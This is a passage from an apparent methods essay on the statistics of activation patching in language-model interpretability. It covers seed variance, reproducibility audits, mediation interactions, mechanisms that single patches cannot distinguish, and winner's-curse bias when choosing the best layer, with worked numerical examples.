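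If the invented Runs A and B each used one seed and 100 prompts, the same figures imply that the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of 0.112 × √2 = 0.158. A change at least as large as the one from 0.42 to 0.21 would then occur by chance in nearly one comparison in five. How much a real pair of runs would differ by chance depends on the seed variance, which nobody can estimate from one seed. Five seeds give only a rough estimate, and allowing for this widens the 95 per cent interval in the last row of the table from about ±0.10 to ±0.14.

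Two conditions limit the formula. First, the seed has to cause a shared shift. If it only picks prompts independently, the seed variance is zero, and one run with 500 prompts is as good as five runs with 100. Second, each seed needs its own prompts. If every run uses the same 100, an unrepresentative selection affects all of them, and adding seeds doesn't average that out.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, deal with the shared-prompt case. They trained 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their starting weights and data order, and proposed a bootstrap that resamples the models and the test examples together. One experiment compared two ways of reducing gender bias, measured as the correlation between the system's errors and the real proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. Both trained BERT on text with swapped pronouns, one from the beginning and the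 other only in a short additional stage. Training from the beginning lowered the correlation by 0.064 more than the additional stage did.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who had resampled only the models would have reported a clear improvement, but the evidence for it is weak when both sources of error are included. The experiment involved no patching, but a patching study with several seeds and one fixed set of prompts has the same structure, and running more seeds doesn't reduce the error that comes from using few prompts.

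### Whether published results can be rerun

All of this assumes that other people can run the experiment. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for interpretability research in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code, attempts an independent replication and fills in a checklist. They applied it to 30 projects and found at least one reproducibility failure in 93.3 per cent of them.

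That figure says little about published papers. An AI research agent had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and only ten were repositories that human researchers had written for published work. The reproducibility checklist also includes items such as duplicated code, which is untidy but doesn't prevent anyone from getting the same result. A project failed an item if any of three evaluation runs failed it. Individual items are more informative:

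| Problem | Share of the 30 projects |
|---|---|
| Some code did not run | 73.3% |
| Replicated results differed from the originals by more than the 5% tolerance | 36.7% |
| Replicated conclusions differed from the originals | 3.3% |
| Key results lacked error bars, intervals or tests | 80.0% |

The numbers often changed in replication, but the conclusions nearly always held. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the original research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, and the replication got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper, and another had a notebook that wouldn't open.

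The last row is the most relevant to the statistical view. All 20 agent-written projects lacked a suitable measure of uncertainty, and so did four of the ten human-written ones. A reader of those 24 projects couldn't tell whether a difference between two runs was larger than expected. The sample is small, and a single human expert checked each project, although the experts agreed with the agent on more than 80 per cent of items.

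### When a claim about one model can ignore seed variance

Defenders of single runs can reply that seed variance doesn't matter for a claim about one trained model. Sellam and colleagues agree that conclusions from a single model apply to that model, and caution only against treating them as facts about its training procedure.

The reply is correct for training seeds. Suppose the standard deviation of 0.10 in the worked case came entirely from retraining. An auditor who wants the average effect in one deployed model can leave out that variation, because the deployed model is fixed. With 10,000 prompts the standard error is then 0.005, and the narrow interval is correct.

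It fails when the seed controls something other than training. If the 0.10 came from the order of the examples in the prompt, the effect would change with each new order even if the model stayed fixed. The same applies if the seed determines which control patches are drawn and the claim is about a margin over them, or if the seed affects how the directions for a partial patch are fitted. In these cases, the standard error is still 0.100 after 10,000 prompts, unless the claim is limited to the particular order, controls or directions that the researcher used.

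The reply also does not help with a claim about a whole kind of language model. Such a claim is about a training procedure, and one trained model is only one sample of what that procedure produces, no matter how many prompts the researcher patched.

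## The view that even a repeated effect does not identify a mechanism

Running more seeds and prompts can make the estimate of a patching effect more precise without explaining the effect. If two mechanisms predict the same result for every patch in an experiment, repeating the experiment cannot distinguish them. Data identify a mechanism only if, under stated assumptions, they could separate it from its rivals. For example, patching a target layer might recover 0.42 of the gap in all ten runs, and the researcher could still be wrong about what the layer does.

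### What a patching effect mixes together

A patch changes one component and leaves the others alone, so its effect depends on what the others are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence with definitions from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a total effect among the routes it takes. They start from the two directions of patching that Heimersheim and Nanda distinguished. With every term a logit difference, the definitions are:

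pure indirect effect = corrupted run with the component restored − corrupted run

natural indirect effect = clean run − clean run with the component corrupted

interaction = natural indirect effect − pure indirect effect

Most studies that rank components by importance report the natural indirect effect, so their scores include the interaction. Recovery is the pure indirect effect divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

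An invented example shows how the same effect can come from different mechanisms. The logit difference depends on two components, A and B, neither of which feeds into the other. In one model they work together, and in another each can largely replace the other.

| Logit difference (invented data) | Cooperating | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | −2 | −2 |
| Only A in its clean state | 0 | 3 |
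| Only B in its clean state | −1 | 2 |
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Pure indirect effect of A | 2 | 5 |
| Natural indirect effect of A | 5 | 2 |
| Interaction | 3 | −3 |

In the cooperating model, restoring A closes 2/6 of the gap, a recovery of 0.33. Corrupting A in the clean run removes 5/6 of the gap, or 0.83. Both figures are correct, and running more seeds will not make them agree. The natural indirect effects of A and B in this model, 5 and 4, also add up to more than the whole gap of 6.

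Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ change in the component × change in its bypass × maximum curvature

The bypass is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. Curvature measures how far the later layers' response is from linear. If the response is linear, or if the corruption leaves the component or the bypass unchanged, the interaction is zero. The proof covers single attention heads and MLPs, but patching a whole layer's output at one token doesn't avoid the problem, because later attention steps still read the unpatched tokens.

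### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched attention heads in both directions and compared the resulting rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt differs by a single word. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used new names and repeated none of them. With the new names, the correlation dropped to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and for the Greater-Than task it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. This fits the formula, since a larger difference between prompts changes both the component and its bypass more.

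An earlier team worked out by hand how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. Name Mover heads copy the right name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads make the Name Mover heads attend less to the repeated name. Induction heads help detect the repetition. The table gives each head's average effect in logits over 1,000 prompt pairs, with a 95 per cent interval and the head's rank among all 144.

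| Head | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover, layer 9 head 9 | 2.58 ± 0.07 (1st) | 0.29 ± 0.04 (12th) |
| Name Mover, layer 9 head 6 | 1.09 ± 0.06 (2nd) | −0.47 ± 0.03 (142nd) |
| S-Inhibition, layer 8 head 6 | −0.02 ± 0.02 (133rd) | 1.21 ± 0.06 (1st) |
| Induction, layer 5 head 5 | 0.02 ± 0.02 (19th) | 1.08 ± 0.03 (2nd) |

The intervals are too narrow for sampling error to explain the disagreement between the columns, and a new draw of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly reproduce both. From the first column to the second, one Name Mover changes from looking helpful to looking harmful, and the S-Inhibition head rises from 133rd place to first. Restoring the S-Inhibition head alone has little effect because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so the heads around it have no repetition to process.

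A group of heads can also switch from helping the model to hurting it, depending on which other heads are active. The published circuit has 26 heads. With those heads intact, ablating the other 118 lowers the logit difference by 1.44, but once the circuit is removed, ablating the same 118 raises it by 1.08.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against subtracting the interaction and ranking heads by what remains, because each ranking misses different parts of the known circuit. Ranking by the pure indirect effect leaves out eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on its position. Ranking by the natural indirect effect moves four backup heads from ranks between 4 and 12 down to ranks between 15 and 128. They suggest reporting the interaction as a warning that an effect depends on context. Their interpretation of individual interactions relies on a circuit that others had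 already analyzed, and they say that other models may not divide into such distinct groups.

Benchmarks can hide the problem. Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers compiled from a known program, where the right answer is certain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction worth measuring in 99 of 129 such models, so a method can do well on such a benchmark without handling interactions.

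### Rival mechanisms that fit every single patch

Interactions make an effect hard to interpret, and even patching every component in turn may not recover the mechanism. Kadu and colleagues explain why with an example in which head A feeds head B and one number summarises each head's output. Patching A causes B to recompute its output from A's new value, while patching B leaves A at its clean value, so neither patch produces a state in which A has changed and B has a value that doesn't follow from A.

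With invented numbers, let B always compute *b* = 2*a*, and let the clean value of *a* be 1. Two mechanisms for the logit difference *y* are:

first mechanism: *y* = *a* + *b*

second mechanism: *y* = *a* + *b* + (*a* − 1)(*b* − 2*a*)

Patching B keeps *a* at 1, which makes the first bracket zero. Patching A keeps *b* equal to 2*a*, which makes the second bracket zero. The extra term is therefore zero in every single-site experiment.

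| Intervention | *a* | *b* | First mechanism | Second mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Patch B | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Patch both | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Trying more values for A or B, one head at a time, only adds points where the mechanisms give the same result. A new clean prompt with a different *a* would distinguish them if the 1 in the formula were a constant, but not if the interaction depended on how far A had moved from its clean value on each prompt.

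The number of untestable possibilities grows with the size of the circuit. Kadu and colleagues considered all mechanisms that a cubic formula can express for idealised components joined by straight-line relations like *b* = 2*a*. Single-site patching can't detect 30.0 per cent of the dimensions of that class when there are two components, and 71.4 per cent when there are five. But on the softmax connections they analysed, which use the function that turns attention scores into weights, no polynomial term goes undetected.

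In trained models, B's recomputed values scatter a little instead of falling exactly on a line, so single patches carry some information about the interaction. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-site patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic mechanisms. But in 171 of those runs, patching both sites made the predicted interaction over ten times as visible, in mean square. The realistic risk with single-site patching is therefore that its evidence is too weak to detect easily through noise, rather than that it gives no evidence.

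### Changing both heads

The remedy is to run the two missing interventions. Kadu and colleagues combine them with two ordinary measurements into a single contrast:

contrast = patch both − patch A and hold B − patch B + clean run

The contrast is 8 − 5 − 6 + 3 = 0 for the first mechanism in the table and 6 + 3 − 6 + 3 = 6 for the second. A contrast of zero means that B has the same effect whether or not A has changed.

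They ran this test on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, with four S-Inhibition heads as A and three Name Movers as B. Each usable run covered one pair of heads on one prompt, with 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a root-mean-square average of 2.62 per cent of its typical size over the 256 combinations. The largest change within a run had a median of 17.4 per cent.

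Kadu and colleagues' preregistered replication on 24 new prompts required the contrast to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1 per cent of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. All eight sentence templates met both limits. The first was easy to meet, because they chose it after finding a median of 0.007 logits in the original runs. The results came closer to the second, with template medians between 0.52 and 0.88 per cent. The second limit is also looser than it seems, because the full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the original runs, so 1 per cent of the range is roughly 6.5 per cent of a typical effect.

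The comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Kadu and colleagues replaced the S-Inhibition heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task, and most of the resulting contrasts were too small to distinguish from rounding noise. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. Kadu and colleagues still class the overall result as exploratory because their registered rule required every criterion to pass.

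This near-additivity doesn't contradict the large interactions in the previous table. The −2.28 logits is one Name Mover's interaction with the whole rest of the model, while the contrast measures its interaction with one S-Inhibition head at a time. S-Inhibition heads are also thought to work by changing what the Name Movers attend to, and so what they write, but the test bypasses that route by forcing the Name Mover's output to a chosen value. The replication therefore supports a claim about how the model combines the two heads' outputs, but it can't show how the S-Inhibition head influences the Name Mover.

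### Stable results with the wrong explanation

A finding can recur across seeds and still have no demonstrated causal role. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They used crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features from the internal states of two models and show which features belong mainly to one of them. Such features are natural candidates for what the fine-tuning added.

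The features passed a reproducibility check across seeds. But in 100 paired ablations, the effect of removing them was not detectably more specific to the task than that of a random control of matched magnitude. One hundred pairs could be too few to detect a small effect, so this doesn't prove that the features do nothing.

A second control suggests that the stability came from differences in the data. Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on the base model alone, giving the two sides different halves of the data. There was no fine-tuning to detect, yet the procedure found 50 to 200 times as many "model-specific" features as in the real comparison, with similar stability across seeds. When both sides received identical data, it found none in any of 12 crosscoders. A consistent difference between two datasets can evidently produce features that recur across seeds.

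A feature's closest match under another seed may also have a different effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, retrained sparse autoencoders on image models and matched the features whose directions agreed best. Li then removed each feature and, separately, its match. Removing the match had nearly the same effect as removing the original feature in only 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. With random directions as a control, the figure was zero. Most of the failures were loose matches. A rule that required close agreement in both the direction a feature adds and the direction it responds to predicted the outcome wrongly for at most 3.4 per cent of pairs. The best available match was therefore weak evidence of a similar effect unless it agreed closely on both directions.

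Interventions have a similar weakness. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that patching along one direction can produce the intended answer by activating a dormant pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted wrong pathways in models to measure how often an intervention succeeds through them. They added units to four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each planted unit fires only if its input exceeds the highest value it reached on any benchmark prompt, so the models' answers to those prompts stayed the same. An intervention that pushes the model into an unusual state can activate the unit. Liu and Chen switched the planted units off and repeated the intervention to see which successes had depended on them.

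One task was to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen used an optimiser to find a direction along which patching would switch the answer. When the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful patches on this task worked mainly through those pathways. After Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carry the real signal, the optimised patches in GPT-2 small still succeeded on 12 to 26 per cent of examples, and every success came mainly from the planted units. The pathways were less of a problem where the natural signal was strong. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with no directions excluded, at most about 7 per cent of the successful patches worked mainly through them.

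The three larger models each had three seeds, which changed the prompts, the planted directions and the optimiser's starting point. None of the main conclusions changed across seeds. A researcher who looked only at success rates would have replicated the result and still explained it by the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen also reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU with the same code and seed. The score of one of their methods for detecting wrong-mechanism successes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. Only the success rate of the optimised patches stayed stable, at 98.6 and then 99.5 per cent, and it is the least informative of these results about the mechanism. Rounding alone barely affects an ordinary patch, but this experiment had to fit directions first, and small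 numerical differences led the fitting to different solutions.

Ordinary patching, which copies the whole state without fitting a direction, did better when Liu and Chen checked unmodified models. They held later units within the ranges seen in normal runs and measured how much of the decision disappeared. No successful full patch lost more than a typical margin between the two answers. The main exception was a restricted search in the Qwen model, where about 30 per cent of successes on the agreement task looked suspicious. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6 per cent when every unit stayed within range and only the combination was abnormal. The result for full patches therefore makes false successes from out-of-range units unlikely, but does not rule out those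 from abnormal combinations.

### Using an effect without explaining it

A defender of patching can reply that people use many effects they can't fully explain. Someone who wants to change a model's answers needs to know whether a patch does so reliably, and they can test that directly on new prompts. Liu and Chen accept this. Unusual activity in later layers may be acceptable if the claim is only that some part of the state is sufficient to control behaviour, but it is a problem if the claim is about how the model normally works.

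A formula can also predict the effect of an intervention without identifying the mechanism behind it. On the indirect object task, Kadu and colleagues fitted two formulas to the single-site data and used them to predict the effect of changing both heads. The formula that added the heads' separate effects explained about 70 per cent of the variance. The one that also estimated interactions did far worse than guessing the average, with an R² of −439, because the data were too weak to determine those interactions.

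Adding the effects of separate ablations can mispredict the effect of ablating two components together. In the Greater-Than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating one early MLP layer in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.37 and ablating the next layer lowered it by 0.52. These effects sum to 0.89, but ablating both layers lowered it by 1.11, because each layer partly compensates for the other. Anyone who plans to change both layers should ablate them together first, which takes one more experiment and no theory of why they interact.

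## How choosing the best layer inflates the first result

All three views take the target layer as given, but researchers usually find it by sweeping through the model and keeping the layer with the highest recovery. That layer's score is too high on average, even if every measurement is unbiased, because a layer can rank first through a large effect, luck with the prompts, or both. The luck doesn't carry over to a new set of prompts. If the researcher in the invented pair of runs chose the target layer this way, some of the layer's fall from 0.42 to 0.21 was predictable. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse.

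### Thirty-two equal layers

Suppose that a model has 32 layers and that patching any one of them would recover 0.10 of the gap, averaged over all prompts of the kind under study. A researcher measures each layer on 40 prompts. If recovery has a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts, each layer's average has a standard error of 0.5/√40, or about 0.08. The largest of 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.07 on average, so if the errors are normal and independent:

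expected best score = 0.10 + 2.07 × 0.08 = 0.27

On new prompts, the same layer should score about 0.10, like all the others. The effect seems to have shrunk by almost two-thirds, although the code has no bug and the model hasn't changed. This outcome is usual, because there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the 32 layers scores above 0.20, twice its true value.

| Layers compared | Expected best score, error 0.08 | Expected best score, error 0.04 |
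|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of layers but in direct proportion to the error. Testing 16 layers instead of 32 lowers the expected best score by about 0.02. Using four times as many prompts halves the error and lowers the expected best score by 0.08.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how the bias depends on sample size in a related setting. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small set of questions. The final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. These figures come from many rounds of selection, so a single sweep over layers may well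 produce a smaller bias.

### When one layer really is better

Choosing the best layer inflates its score even when that layer really does have a larger effect. Suppose one layer has a true recovery of 0.20 and the other 31 stay at 0.10, with the same error of 0.08. The better layer then scores highest in only about 24 per cent of sweeps, and in the rest the top layer has a true recovery of only 0.10. When the better layer does score highest, its average score is 0.29, so even a researcher who has found the right layer should expect the measured effect to be about a third smaller on new prompts.

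Usually the true effects vary across all the layers. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case, which they adapted from a rule that breeders use to predict how much of a selected trait the next generation will inherit. If the true effects have standard deviation *s* and the independent errors have standard deviation *e*, the share of the winner's advantage over the average layer that survives on new data is:

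surviving share = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With a mean of 0.10, *s* = 0.06 and *e* = 0.08, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the best of 32 layers should score about 0.31, which is 0.21 above the mean. The surviving share is 0.36, so the selected layer's true recovery averages 0.17, which is 0.07 above the mean.

The bias shrinks as the gaps between layers grow. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper on the optimizer's curse, tabulate it for three options with evenly spaced true values. If the options are equal, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 with a gap of one standard error between neighbours, 0.21 with two, and 0.07 with three. (The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of one because of a simulation error.) A layer far above the rest therefore needs little correction. This probably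 applies to Liu's three layers in Pythia-1B, because they still restored nearly all of the lost probability on orderings outside Liu's search over sets of layers.

### Errors that layers share

A sweep usually tests every layer on the same prompts. If the sample happens to contain prompts on which patching works well anywhere, all the scores rise together. This shared error doesn't help one layer beat another, and it lowers the scores as often as it raises them, so it adds nothing to the average bias. If the errors of any two layers have the same correlation ρ, *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) shows that the bias is the same as for independent errors that are smaller by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For the 32 equal layers:

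expected best score = 0.10 + 2.07 × 0.08 × √(1 − ρ)

A correlation of ρ = 0.75 halves the bias and lowers the expected best score to 0.18. In a real transformer, neighbouring layers should have more similar errors than distant ones, since each layer's output includes what earlier layers added, so a single ρ is only an approximation. At this correlation, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.07 and can still move every score in a run up or down by that much.

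### Tai's audit of restored arithmetic answers

Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, chose the layer separately from testing it, which makes the fall visible in real patching data. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and most of the problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level math word problems. Tai misled the models in three ways. The few-shot condition added worked examples with wrong answers, the puzzle condition mixed a misleading riddle into the question, and the sycophancy condition began with a confident false claim from the user.

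Tai kept only problems that a model answered correctly without the misleading text and wrongly with it. In the puzzle condition, finding 100 of them took 236 problems for Qwen and 404 for Llama. The audit then had three stages:

1. Select. Patch every second layer plus the last one, mostly on 30 problems per condition, and find the layer that restores the most right answers. Tai also varied how many generated tokens the patch covered, from 1 to 16.
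2. Freeze. Fix that layer and a patch length of one token.
3. Audit. Apply the frozen patch to 100 problems that were not in the sweep, and compare the clean source with other sources.

After the patch, the model writes the rest of its solution, and the problem counts as recovered if the final number is right. The model solves every problem in the clean run and none in the corrupted run, so the gap between the two runs is always 1. Recovery is therefore the share of problems that the patch fixes, and small denominators can't distort it.

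Layers differed by more than chance in three of the six conditions, after a correction for the five patch lengths. These were the puzzle condition in both models and the few-shot condition in Llama. For the Qwen puzzle condition, the sweep picked layer 26, the second-to-last, and recovery then fell:

| Qwen, puzzle condition, layer 26 | Problems | Recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep that chose the layer | 30 | 60% | 42–76% |
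| Rerun with the layer frozen | 100 | 47% | 38–57% |
| Source audit | 100 | 40% | 31–50% |

All three rows use GSM8K. The 100 audit problems don't overlap with the 30 in the sweep, but Tai doesn't make clear whether the two sets of 100 overlap with each other, so the last row may not be an independent second test. Tai also tried the frozen patch on 50 problems from MATH-500, a harder benchmark, and got 26 per cent in one run and 28 in another. Those figures don't belong in the same sequence because the change in benchmark could explain the drop.

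Choosing the best layer could produce a fall about as large as the one from 60 to 47 per cent. One layer's score on 30 problems has a standard error of about 9 points, so picking the best of 15 equally good layers would inflate its score by about 16 points if their errors were independent. The real bias was probably smaller, because the layers were tested on the same problems and their scores differed widely, with the best 57 points above the worst. Sampling error could also explain the fall, since two samples of these sizes with the same underlying rate would differ by 13 points or more about one time in five.

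The best layer's score did not clearly fall in the Llama puzzle condition. That layer beat the worst by 40 points in the sweep, so it recovered at least 40 per cent. It scored 39 per cent in the rerun and 45 per cent in the audit. Scores fall on average after the best layer is selected, but they can rise in individual cases.

### Claiming a band instead of a peak

Tai also tested how stable the choice of layer was. For each condition, Tai split the sweep's problems into random halves 5,000 times and checked whether both halves had the same best layer. In a second test, Tai used one half to pick a band of all layers with at least 30 per cent recovery. On the other half, Tai subtracted the average recovery outside the band from the average inside it.

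| Condition | Same best layer in both halves | Held-out gap, band minus other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, puzzle | 33.3% | 32.6 points (19.3 to 43.3) |
| Llama, few-shot | 0% | 45.1 points (30.2 to 60.3) |
| Llama, puzzle | 49.3% | 17.7 points (4.0 to 34.6) |
| Qwen, few-shot (not confirmed) | 51.7% | 5.5 points (−9.2 to 20.0) |

In the first three rows, which are the confirmed conditions, the bands replicate on the other half of the problems, but most of the best layers do not. The Llama few-shot condition has the largest gap, and its two halves never gave the same best layer. The halves most often gave the same best layer in a condition that failed the test for localisation, so agreement on the exact layer is a poor guide to whether there is an effect.

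Part of the disagreement comes from the method. Each half has only 15 problems, so a single problem changes a layer's score by nearly 7 points. Both halves also come from the same fixed set, so if two layers fix the same total number of problems and one leads in the first half, the other must lead in the second. Two separate samples of 15 problems wouldn't have this built-in disagreement. Picking layers at random would have produced agreement in about 6 per cent of the Llama splits, so the observed rate of zero suggests that splitting a fixed set had this kind of effect. Tai cautions that the split results are not independent replications.

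Changing the number format also moved the peak. The main sweep used model weights compressed to 4 bits. When Tai repeated the Qwen puzzle sweep in BF16, the best layer was 20 instead of 26, with recovery of 47 per cent at layer 20 and 30 per cent at layer 26. Tai concludes that a middle-to-late band survives the change. That is reasonable, but the band has a gap at layer 24, where recovery was 23 per cent. Layers 18, 20, 22, 26 and 27 reach the 30 per cent threshold.

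Layer 27 is the last layer, and a one-token patch there can change only the next token the model writes, yet it still recovered 40 per cent of the problems. Restoring the first token of the solution is evidently enough to recover many answers, so a band of layers that extends to the end of the model need not be where the arithmetic happens. The data support the claim that patching in the later half of Qwen usually restores more answers than patching earlier, and this is more likely to replicate than the claim that "layer 26 repairs the reasoning".

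### Choosing on one set and testing on another

The most direct remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and report its recovery on another. The chance variation that raised the layer's score on the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new score is unbiased. The second test also takes little effort if prompts are easy to produce. A sweep of 32 layers over 40 prompts takes 1,280 patched runs, and the same number of runs would test the chosen layer on 1,280 new prompts.

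Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of skipping this precaution in models that process EEG recordings of brain activity, though they fitted a probe to each layer instead of patching it. Picking the layer with the best test score gave a result 0.034 higher on average, on scales from 0 to 1, than picking the layer on separate validation data. The largest difference was 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, the two methods gave opposite answers to whether an inner layer beat the output layer. The 0.034 isn't all inflation, because the layer picked on validation data was sometimes really worse.

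Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a larger drop in a search over the 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B. The study scored each head by how well the distances between its representations of demographic groups matched the differences between those groups' answers in opinion surveys. For groups defined by age and political party, the best head had a correlation of 0.74, which fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose the head on part of the data and scored it on the rest. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The weaker correlation lost a larger share of its size, as the formula for the surviving share predicts when the errors are similar.

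A held-out score is unbiased but can still be wrong. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from their systems' reported gains, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also found that, over whole runs, accepting a new instruction only if it won on a held-out second half of the questions did no better than always keeping the top scorer. A researcher should therefore give the held-out recovery its own confidence interval, and shouldn't use the same held-out prompts to pick another layer if the first one gives a weak result.

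If there are no spare prompts, a researcher can estimate the surviving share from the sweep and shrink the winner's score accordingly. When Hu and Tang tried this with sets of 16 questions, the winners' average advantage was 5.0 points too high before shrinking and within 0.6 points of the held-out value afterwards. The share was hard to estimate from a single run, so the correction works better across many sweeps than for any one of them.

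### Correcting for the number of layers

A significance test can also account for choosing the best layer. In the example of 32 equal layers, a layer chosen in advance would score above 0.23 by chance only 5 per cent of the time. For the best of the 32, if their errors are independent, that threshold rises to 0.34. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of layers, so each layer must reach p < 0.05/32, or 0.0016. This can be too strict when the layers' errors are correlated.

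Robbani used a method that keeps the correlation. After the search over heads, Robbani patched Mistral-7B to test whether the model uses the information it represents. Each patch copied the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer from a prompt about one demographic group into a prompt about another, at the token that states the person's identity. Robbani measured how far the model's predicted survey answers moved towards the real answers of the group in the first prompt, compared with a patch at a random layer. The sweep covered all 32 layers for six combinations of attributes.

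If the choice of layer made no difference, each measured effect would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the effects at random, using the same flips at every layer, and records the highest test statistic across layers. The corrected p-value is the share of flips in which this maximum is at least as high as the one in the real data. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias* describes two families of correction, and this test belongs to the one that covers every possible selection at once.

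That 2026 paper also lists the other family of methods, which condition on this particular layer having been chosen as the best and adjust the estimate accordingly.

In Robbani's result for race and political ideology, layer 11 had the strongest effect of the 32 layers. The same data give p = 0.066 if layer 11 is treated as the winner among 32, and p = 0.0020 if it is treated as fixed in advance. Robbani could report the smaller value because an earlier search over heads had identified layer 11 before the patching sweep. This was still one of 12 tests at fixed layers, which lowers the threshold to 0.0042, and it was the only one to pass.

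### Twelve pairs and 240 items

Those p-values also depend on what counts as one observation. For each combination of attributes, Robbani tested 12 pairs of groups on 20 survey questions each, or 240 items. The 20 items in a pair share the same two identities, so they are no more independent than prompts that share a seed. If a fifth of the variance lies between pairs and the total variance is 1, then:

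variance of the mean = 0.2/12 + 0.8/240 = 0.02

Fifty independent items would give the same variance. Asking 200 questions per pair instead of 20 would raise that number only to 59, whereas doubling the number of pairs would raise it to 100.

Robbani therefore averaged the 20 questions within each pair and flipped the signs of the 12 averages, which allows 4,096 combinations. Both columns below include the correction for 32 layers.

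| Attributes | p-value, 240 items | p-value, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 |
| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 |

Four of the six combinations have a significant layer when items are the unit of analysis, but none does when pairs are. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out real effects, though the 240 items provide less evidence than 240 independent items would.

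The choice of statistic can also change which layer comes out best. For race and religion, patching layer 7 moved the answers by 0.0030 and layer 10 by 0.0026, but neither passed even the test on 240 items. Layer 1 passed it with a shift of only 0.0010, because its effect was more consistent. Ranking layers by average effect would select a different layer than ranking them by test statistic, so researchers have to settle the ranking rule before the sweep.

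### A layer noticed in the first sweep

Layer 1 had not been part of any prediction. Robbani noticed it during a first sweep over three combinations of attributes, one of which was race and religion. At layer 1, that combination has p = 0.016 over the 12 pairs. Layer 1 got its own test only because it had stood out in those data, so Robbani labels the result as affected by selection. The same p-value would look like fair evidence if layer 1 had been chosen in advance.

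A layer chosen this way can still be tested on data that played no part in choosing it. Robbani later added three more combinations, with layer 1 fixed in advance. The p-values were 0.033 for race and party, 0.12 for education and income, and 0.77 for race and ideology, where the average effect was in the wrong direction. None meets the threshold of 0.0042, and Robbani leaves the role of layer 1 as a hypothesis to test in another model.

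## Why the control mean and the strongest control can give different verdicts

Scoring a layer on new prompts removes the bias from having picked the highest-scoring layer, but it doesn't show that the layer is special. Testing that requires controls, and the verdict can depend on whether the layer is compared with their mean or with the strongest one. In the invented Run B, the target layer scored 0.07 above the control mean but 0.03 below the strongest control.

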